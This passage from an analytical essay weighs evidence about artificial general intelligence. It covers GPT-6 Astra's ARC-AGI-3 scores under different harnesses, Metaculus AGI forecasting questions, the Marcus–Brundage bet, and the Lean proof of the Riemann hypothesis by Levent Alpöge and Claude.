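The table of scores by effort level is more informative than the two headline scores. Astra's score varied greatly with reasoning effort under the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter, where it scored 96.7% with reasoning turned off.

This is odd if the adapter works mainly by keeping the hidden reasoning, since there is little to keep when reasoning is off. In that row, at least, the gain from 35.2% to 96.7% presumably came from having a fuller record of the game. It is also odd that, in the Standard column, a little reasoning was worse than none. At the low setting, Astra may have worked mostly in its hidden reasoning, which the harness discarded, while with reasoning off it put more into its notes. That is a guess, but it fits the general pattern, in which Astra seems to have been able to work out nearly all of the games as long as it had access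 to its earlier conclusions.

ARC Prize's original policy allowed no harness on its official leaderboard, so only a score Astra achieved without one would count. It argued that a future AGI would not need "task-specific external handholding". Its own tests gave it good reason for the policy. It had hired researchers to build harnesses while showing them only three of the public games. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The researchers had evidently supplied a strategy that suited some games and not others, so the score measured their cleverness as well as the model's.

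That argument doesn't apply to the Provider Adapter. OpenAI's settings contain no hints about games, are available to customers for any long task, and worked across games that OpenAI had not seen. They are also closer to the conditions of the human test. The volunteers did not have to reconstruct their train of thought from a note after every move, and most people would probably do badly if they did.

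ARC Prize still has a reasonable case for the Standard harness, and now reports both scores with labels. The shared interface lets it compare companies on equal terms, and gives the model all the information it needs to solve each game. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should succeed under those conditions. A person with a bad memory can learn to keep a good notebook, and a system that could do anything people can could learn this too. On this view, Astra's 62.7% measures a real skill, deciding what to write down, and Astra was still mediocre at it.

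The adapter score is more useful to someone choosing a system for a job, because the system will be used with the adapter. Burnell and colleagues take this position when they recommend judging the whole system. The Standard score is better for judging whether a model can organise its own memory. Neither harness tests whether Astra learns anything lasting, because the notes and reasoning last for only one game. Success on ARC-AGI-3 would therefore not earn a model any of the marks that GPT-5 lost for long-term memory in Hendrycks and colleagues' table.

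The choice of harness can even change which model is best. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports both scores for several later models.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's list of results, which doesn't name the harness, but it was almost certainly the adapter, given the Standard score of 81.2%. GPT-6.2 beats Fable 5.2 by about two points with the adapter and loses by eleven without it, so which one could be called "the most intelligent model" on this test depends on whether the adapter is used.

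### How Astra played

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average it used about half as many. The baseline is the median among people who finished the level, which is harder to beat than a median that includes people who gave up.

Before the launch, ARC Prize thought that machines might learn to finish the games but would need far more moves than people. It now reports that leading models, once they understand how a game works, tend to play it about as efficiently as people do. If that also holds with the Standard harness, Astra's 62.7% probably reflects games it never worked out more than games it finished slowly.

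Astra's notes give some idea of how it did so well. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted, and what to do next. One plan, an ordered list of changes to coloured mechanisms on the screen, began "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In a separate trial that also let it write and run programs, Astra built small libraries of tools for particular games. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would go. People in the human test had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats that trial as a measure of the model and its software together.

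Needing few moves is only part of what Chollet meant by intelligence in 2019, because his formula divides by both experience and prior knowledge. Counting moves measures the experience a player gets inside the game. It does not measure the relevant knowledge the player brought along, which for Astra could include practice on many other games. The private games' unfamiliar design limits how far such practice could help, and people also bring a lifetime of experience with objects and puzzles. Still, the results establish "as efficiently as a human" only for the number of moves.

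Astra cost much more per game than the human players. Its best run averaged about $340 a game over the 55 semi-private games, while ARC Prize paid volunteers roughly $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game completed. ARC Prize also calculates that the energy a brain uses in one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. That comparison is rather unfair to Astra, because it counts only energy for the brain but the full retail price for the model.

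### The rest of the field

Other companies caught up within weeks. ARC Prize lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5% in mid-October and Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% in November. Scores drop sharply below the very best models.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | 61.4% | 10.1% |
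| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 2026 | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small differ by two points on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but by seventy on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Different harnesses may explain some of the larger gap, since the list doesn't label them. But a gap this large suggests that a good ARC-AGI-2 score is a poor guide to whether a model can explore an unfamiliar game and work out its goal. This supports keeping ARC-AGI-3 as a separate test, at least for models that haven't saturated it.

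The results of the 2026 competition came out on 4 December. Entrants had to work offline on limited hardware and publish their methods. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 went unclaimed.

One entrant, Frieder (2026), described the method in detail in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*. The system used an open model, compressed to run on a single graphics card. For each game, an agent tested its guesses with short bursts of moves, then saved the confirmed rules, the ideas it had ruled out and any useful scripts in files it could consult later. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

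That is higher than Astra's 62.7% with the Standard harness, although the two scores come from different sets of games. The higher score is probably due to good note-taking, which helps a lot on these games, and to Frieder having designed the note-taking and some further training with them in mind. Hardly anyone would conclude that Frieder's small model is more generally intelligent than Astra. Because narrower systems can now get fairly high scores, a score of about 75% is weaker evidence of generality than it would have seemed in March. A score near 100% from a general-purpose model with ordinary settings has lost less of its value as evidence, because no specialised entry has matched it under the competition's rules.

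### "AGI has arrived"

Days before OpenAI spoke of an AGI era, Altman had said that AGI was close to being an irrelevant marketing term. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". The term had lost its legal force for OpenAI in April, when the company's agreement with Microsoft stopped depending on it.

"AGI era" is also a looser term than "AGI". An era can begin with a system that does only some of what people expected, just as the jet age began while most passengers still flew on propeller planes. Someone could accept that Astra opened an AGI era and deny that it was an AGI. A reader who saw the phrase next to "99.9%" on a test with AGI in its name might well miss that distinction.

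ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in what models could do, but said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. The Next Web reports that its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote, "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize gives two reasons. First, it had said at the launch that saturating the test would not be proof of AGI. Second, the games are small and orderly. The same move always has the same effect and every level has a definite end, which is often not true of real work.

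These are fair reasons, and the first answers the charge that ARC Prize changed its mind after the result. But ARC Prize had taken scores near zero as evidence of a large gap between machines and people, so a score near 100% has to be some evidence that the gap has narrowed. ARC Prize more or less accepts this when it calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization".

OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, so puzzle games are indirect evidence of it at best. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer software, OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, down from 75. These gains are useful, particularly the speed, but Astra eliminated only about a fifth of Sol's failures. It improved more on the puzzle games, which OpenAI chose to put first, where it gained about three-fifths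 of the score Sol had missed with the Standard harness.

There is less evidence on professional tasks. The news site EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional work. That may mean little, since an earlier model had already matched experts on it, leaving little room to improve. Models still fell short of people on longer projects. METR credited Astra with finishing software tasks that take a person about a week, yet two months after Astra's release, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index still failed to satisfy the judges on more than half of the freelance projects. These results did not meet a strict reading of the charter's "most economically valuable work", though someone who counts self-contained tasks on a computer could make a decent argument that they did.

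According to The Next Web, Emily Forlini of Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch announcement and found that five numbers had changed. Astra's reported rate of false statements went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The reported score of a rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, on the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark fell from 87.8% to 78%. These changes may have been honest corrections made in a hurry, but they are a good reason to give more weight to tests run by someone other than the developer, such as ARC Prize's tests with the games.

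### The invention gap

ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027. Faisal says the test will aim at the "invention gap", meaning tasks that can't be solved without a new idea. ARC Prize also says it is looking for ways to test open-ended innovation and "recursive self-improvement", in which AI makes itself better.

ARC Prize had already described a gap of this kind in the spring, when scores were still close to zero. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate work in a field if they already know enough about it and their answers can be checked exactly. Programming meets both conditions fairly well. The paper claims that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of a field in this way, and that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still well out of reach.

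Astra's results are evidence against the first half of that argument. ARC Prize had made the private games unlike the public ones, and nobody told Astra the goal, but it still usually needed fewer moves than the typical successful player. The results are not evidence against the second half, because a player can test a guess at once by making a move and the game shows when a level is finished, whereas a new scientific idea may take months to check.

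That will make a test of invention hard to design. A benchmark needs a scoring rule, but an examiner who already has the answer is asking for an idea that somebody has had before. The examiner could use an unpublished idea, but only until its inventors publish it and the next model is trained on it. Or the examiner could ask for something that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a faster program for a known problem. But then the model again has an exact measure of success, and reasoning models already do well when they have one.

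## Criteria written down in advance, and whether the standard moved

People who deny that a machine is AGI are often accused of moving the goalposts. The accusation is hard to check because most of them never wrote down what would satisfy them. A few people did, usually because they were making a forecast or a bet and needed resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide the outcome.

### Metaculus's "weakly general" AI

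In January 2020, a few months before GPT-3 appeared, the forecasting website Metaculus opened the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). It set four conditions that a typical college-educated person should find easy, and required a single system to meet them all.

| Condition | What the system must do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver prize | Models have passed easier versions |
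| Winograd schemas | Score at least 90% on a robust set | Almost certainly met |
| SAT mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Score met, training limit unconfirmed |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | Probably feasible, with no known qualifying run |

Loebner's silver prize was for a program that passed in text alone. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) ranks this condition as the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which judges try to make the machine fail. Metaculus's administrators noticed that judges in past Loebner contests had asked trick questions about language, so they expect well-informed judges here too. GPT-4.5 passed Jones and Bergen's version of the Turing test, but that was a different test because the judges mostly made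 small talk.

A commercial chatbot can also fail the test for a reason unrelated to its intelligence. If a judge asks for something the developer has trained it to refuse, the refusal reveals that it is a machine. The developer could remove that training for the test, but has little reason to.

In a Winograd schema, changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" means the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small," "it" means the suitcase. The machine has to identify which object the pronoun refers to. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, a large set of such sentences, just short of the required score. Later models would presumably pass, because they are much better with language.

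The SAT is an American university entrance exam, and a mathematics score of 600 out of 800 was at the 75th percentile in 2016. GPT-4 scored 700, though OpenAI gave it most of the questions as text. The limit on SAT exams in the training data was a sensible precaution against memorised answers. But developers now train models on much of the public web, which must contain more than ten of these exams, and they rarely disclose what they used. A model could therefore fail the SAT condition because of its training data, even if it can help to settle famous problems in number theory.

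In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to do many things correctly before earning any points, so a program that learns from points gets almost no guidance. In 2018 an OpenAI program sometimes found all 24 rooms, but only after far more than 100 hours of play. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games suggest that it could now find them all easily. Its training data may also have included descriptions of the game, which the question does not forbid.

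Anthony wanted one integrated system, not a set of specialised programs joined together. It should be able, for example, to explain its answer to an SAT problem or report on its progress in the game. This looked very hard in 2020, because the best program for each task could do little else. It is now probably the easiest part, because any leading model that met the four conditions could also talk about them. But nobody seems to have tested one model on all four, and OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4.5, the model with the best result in the conversation test.

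### The stricter question and the moving dates

Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, opened a harder question in August 2020. It also has four conditions for a single system:

- Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which people can send pictures and sound as well as text.
- Control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions.
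- Average 90% on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject.
- Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

Models have almost certainly met the exam and programming conditions. They have not passed the long conversation test, and no robot is known to have built the car. Barnett's question can be settled by a public demonstration, by a confident and credible statement from the developers, or by a majority vote of Barnett and two AI experts. A company that believed its system met the conditions could settle the question by announcing it, but no company has done so.

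Copies of the two pages from different months show how the median forecasts moved. The February 2025 entries come from Metaculus itself, and the March 2026 entry comes from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | Stricter question |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 2026 | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June to October 2033 |
| March 2026 | No copy | September 2032 |
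| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

During this period the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from almost zero to over 90%, yet both median forecast dates ended up later than they began. One explanation is that forecasters learned which conditions would cause delays. Another is that many of them answered once and never updated their forecasts. The date for the weak question also depends partly on when somebody chooses to organise a traditional Turing test and a session of Montezuma's Revenge. In the latest copy, the middle half of the Metaculus forecasts ran from September 2026 to November 2029, a wide range for tasks that mostly look achievable.

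The criteria stayed fixed, and neither question had resolved by December 2026. Someone who defined AGI by the weak conditions in 2020 should now think that it is very close, or that existing systems would already qualify if anyone ran the tests. Under the strict conditions, AGI has not arrived, because the robot requirement is still unmet.

### What wording does to expert forecasts

Two people can also seem to disagree about AI because they have read different questions. In Grace and colleagues' survey, researchers gave an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047 and of "full automation of labor" by 2116. The first question was about tasks and the second was about occupations.

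In the previous year's survey, the forecasts were 2060 for high-level machine intelligence, which was defined by tasks, and 2164 for the automation of all occupations. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys, and the forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. In the later survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks made the forecast 69 years later, a difference about five times as large as the change between surveys.

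A newspaper that quoted the first wording one year and the second the next could report that experts had lost confidence in AI, even though the forecasts under both wordings had moved earlier. People who seem to have moved a standard may have been answering two different questions, so it is worth checking before accusing them.

### The Marcus and Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. Under the terms they set out in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Marcus then gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If AI can do fewer than eight, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage would need to be about 91% sure of winning for the bet to be worth taking on financial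 grounds alone.

They agreed that eight successes would be "strong evidence" for the "general" in artificial general intelligence. The system may be tailored somewhat to different tasks, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The judges may also count a task that nobody has attempted, if they think AI could do it with about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

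The judges have not ruled on anything yet, so the last column contains only estimates.

| Task | Level | Estimate for December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its twists, jokes and motives | Ordinary adult | Probably feasible |
| Answer questions about a new novel reliably | Ordinary adult | Probably feasible |
| Write good short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | Ordinary adult | Close |
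| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | Close |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | Close |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Expert | Close, depending on how strictly judges read "bug-free" |
| Write Pulitzer-quality books with little or no human help | The best people | No good evidence |
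| Write Oscar-quality screenplays with little or no human help | The best people | No good evidence |
| Make Nobel-quality discoveries with little or no human help | The best people | Closest in mathematics |
| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | The best people | Probably feasible |

Astra nearly saturated ARC Prize's video games with OpenAI's own harness, and the whole run cost about $19,000, a small fraction of what the bet allows. It also finished the puzzle game Portal in 24 hours for $571, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. Portal is an old game with plenty of solutions online, so this is weaker evidence than the ARC games. In Minecraft, Astra got further than any other AI in a 141-hour test, but Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that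 it farmed potatoes for several hours after a monster blew it up. The judges will have to decide whether results like this amount to mastering the basics.

The threshold of eight is demanding because only seven tasks remain without the Pulitzer book, the Oscar screenplay and the Nobel discovery. Even if AI does all seven, Brundage still needs at least one success at a level that almost no human reaches. A reader commented under the original post that the three prize-level tasks would show much more than AGI, which seems right. Eight successes would be good evidence of generality. But a system that managed only seven, and so lost Brundage the bet, might still be more versatile than any living person.

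An early forecast in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, based on only 54 forecasters. Marcus also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, as *2025 in AI predictions* records.

Marcus and Brundage changed one criterion after publishing the list. The mathematician Daniel Litt doubted that the proof task was well designed, so they limited it to papers that rely on mathematics already available in computer-checkable form, and set a pass mark of 20 papers out of 20. This made the task easier, but they announced and explained the change long before any result depended on it.

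Written criteria can still turn out to be vague. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. That summer, as AI proved dozens of theorems, she decided that she had been wrong. When she scored her ten predictions for Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she found this one "a bit more ambiguous than I assumed". AI was still far from passing another of her tests, planning a wedding.

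### The Riemann hypothesis

A famous conjecture makes a better criterion than a prize-worthy novel, because its statement is fixed and a computer can check a proof of it. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is the conjecture that all the nontrivial zeros of a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed lie on a single line. In 2023 Bubeck suggested that proving it in the proof-checking language Lean might be "the real test of intelligence" for a machine.

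De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, recount how quickly AI reached that point. In May 2026 it disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In September OpenAI released a proof for the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The announcement started a heated dispute over how much mathematicians and AI had each contributed. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems.

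One of these results was a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had long known that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie less than 1/2 from the critical line, and the full hypothesis requires that distance to be zero. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that AI had lowered the bound to 3/8. At a dinner on 19 November, somebody asked Aaronson whether AI was still several years from proving the full hypothesis. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more, and he woke up to the news that AI had apparently proved it.

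Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. A day later, the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Hardly anyone had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Metaculus forecast for a proof was in the 2040s in July and still 2035 just before the announcement, though it notes that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date. When asked, Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within 40 days.

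### What Alpöge contributed

Alpöge says he chose the direction. He had been working on combining two very different ideas in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude towards the right counterpart in the real problem. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Claude made one of the decisive suggestions, about how long a certain chain of constructions should be. His timeline of the advances leading to the proof runs from a result OpenAI announced on 6 October to 16 November.

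In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that it is no sign that AGI has arrived, because AGI would not have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide the work. His standard on this point has not changed, since his bet with Brundage almost two years earlier had already required discoveries "with little or no human involvement."

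He has been consistent, but his argument is less convincing. Mathematicians who need a colleague's guidance are still generally intelligent, and very few of them could have done Claude's share. Alpöge's role is evidence against Claude being autonomous, and therefore against it meeting the definition in OpenAI's charter. It is much weaker evidence against Claude meeting definitions that don't require autonomy.

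### A warning sign named in advance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could cause human extinction, took the proof very seriously. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky calls the Riemann hypothesis the mathematical result that people had most often named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. With earlier results, a sceptic could reasonably suspect that AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to be easy for it. Naming a problem beforehand removes most of that suspicion, because the problem is chosen before anyone knows whether AI can solve it.

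Yudkowsky doesn't count how often people had named it, though Bubeck's remark and the Metaculus question both support him. The rest of his argument is a prediction that the same methods will make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which would include making better AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%, which is short of weapons grade, using a process that could probably enrich it further.

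He did not say that Claude was AGI, and his argument doesn't depend on that. A system could be dangerous because it was extremely good at AI research and a few related skills, even if it was very bad at unrelated tasks. So someone can fully accept his warning and learn little from it about how broad an AI system's abilities are.

### Proofs that nobody understands

Alpöge published no paper to go with the Lean code. He first said a written version would run to over 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking and said the true figure was about 60,000. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true."

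De Toffoli and Duede want to reserve the word "proof" for arguments that people can share and understand. For most of history, anyone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true. Other people could then follow those ideas, check them for themselves, and use them elsewhere. They can do none of this with an argument that no person can follow.

The objection came after the result, but the idea behind it is older. In February, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) had already distinguished a proof's formal correctness from its "epistemic value", meaning how well it serves the purposes that proofs should serve in mathematical practice. Bubeck had raised a similar doubt in 2023. Mathematicians had much the same argument in the 1970s, when a computer checked the many cases in the proof of the four-colour theorem.

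De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians have not yet got what they usually get from a proof, but they may not have to wait long. Alpöge expected the argument to become much simpler almost immediately, and later bet that most of it would turn out to be unnecessary. Terence Tao had argued that summer, in a lecture McBurnett discusses, that mathematicians should give less credit for being first and more for "proof digestion", which includes giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof".

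Their objection is less relevant to what Claude can do. Claude and Alpöge settled a hypothesis that had been open for 167 years, and their result, like a chess move, is no worse for being hard to explain. The missing explanation would be relevant to generality if Claude had tried to write a readable account and failed, since mathematicians ordinarily have to explain their work. Alpöge said that he couldn't produce anything readable, which suggests but doesn't establish that Claude has this weakness.

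### What the proofs show about generality

After OpenAI's October results, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the new system could be either a real step towards AGI or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data "with no generality whatsoever". He couldn't tell which, because OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor how often the system failed.

The history of chess shows why it matters whether a narrow system could pass the same test. In 2023 most people would have said that no narrow system could prove the Riemann hypothesis. By late 2026 there was a plausible way to build one that could, by training a model on enormous numbers of problems, checking every attempt with Lean, and rewarding the ones that passed. Nobody has shown that a narrow system built this way could have proved the hypothesis, but the possibility is serious enough to lower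 the likelihood ratio, which makes a proof weaker evidence of general intelligence.

The proof may still be evidence. In Alpöge's account, Claude followed a mathematician's half-formed idea in conversation, transferred it from one area of number theory to another, and proposed constructions that surprised him. A system that could only manipulate Lean would have been little use for that. Mathematics at this level is also broad, and Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, considers that autumn a revolution with no real parallel in the history of mathematics.

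Of the five criteria that recur in the debate, making discoveries is the one that machines seemed furthest from meeting in 2023, when Bubeck said that GPT-4 couldn't discover anything new. The proofs show that machines have now met it in mathematics, by any reasonable standard. In the same month, the best agent still failed on more than half of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. Like an olympiad medal, a proof is much weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than it would be of a person's.

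### Which changes were warranted

The standard for AGI has moved, but in more than one direction and for reasons of very different quality.

Researchers have dropped some tests because narrow methods could pass them. ARC's designers left the kind of puzzle that brute-force search had solved in 2020 out of the new version they launched in 2025. Chess stopped being accepted as a test for the same reason after Deep Blue. These changes were warranted because they were based on how the tests were passed, not on a wish to keep a particular machine from qualifying. The retreat from the Turing test after 2025 was mostly warranted too. The same model's win rate doubled when Jones and Bergen gave it a persona, so the score was measuring something besides intelligence.

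The case for raising the bar from an ordinary person to an expert is more mixed. Metaculus's weak question, from 2020, required things that a typical college-educated person could do easily. The December 2024 bet required work of Pulitzer and Nobel quality, and the 2026 Forecasting Research survey set its bar at the 90th-percentile professional. High standards are not entirely new, since in 2005 Nilsson wanted machines that could do everybody's job. They also make sense for anyone who wants to know when employers will stop hiring people. But ordinary people have general intelligence, so a standard that nearly all of them fail is too high for testing whether a machine has it. Critics who rely on such a standard should say that they are now asking about something else.

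Dropping physical skills made the criteria for AGI easier to meet. Wozniak's 2007 test required a robot to make coffee, and Barnett's 2020 criteria still required a machine to assemble a model car. Morris and colleagues made physical tasks optional in 2023. A year later, Marcus and Brundage left cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, one of Marcus's earlier proposals, out of their bet because they didn't want it to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. Those are good reasons, but they led Marcus, a prominent sceptic, to agree to a lower standard, which people who accuse sceptics of always raising it tend to overlook. Leaving out physical tasks is fair if the claim is only about cognitive work, but not if someone goes on to say that machines can do most jobs, since a great many jobs involve lifting, cleaning or repairing things.

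Companies have lowered the standard with the least justification. OpenAI's 2018 charter set a demanding one, based on autonomy and paid work. At a press briefing for Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", in remarks that Siegler reproduces. No finding since the charter had shown that autonomy or paid work was the wrong criterion. Brockman's statement is also much harder to check than a claim about performance at most paid work, and OpenAI had a product to sell.

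Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared AGI to a region whose borders blur as one gets near. The Metaculus questions fit this comparison well. In 2020, a machine that could hold a conversation, pass a school exam and explore a video game must have seemed about as close to AGI as one that could do a job. People saw how far apart those abilities can be only once models got close. Someone who never set a criterion and now hesitates over where to draw the line may simply be seeing the question more clearly, but OpenAI put its criterion in writing eight years before Astra.
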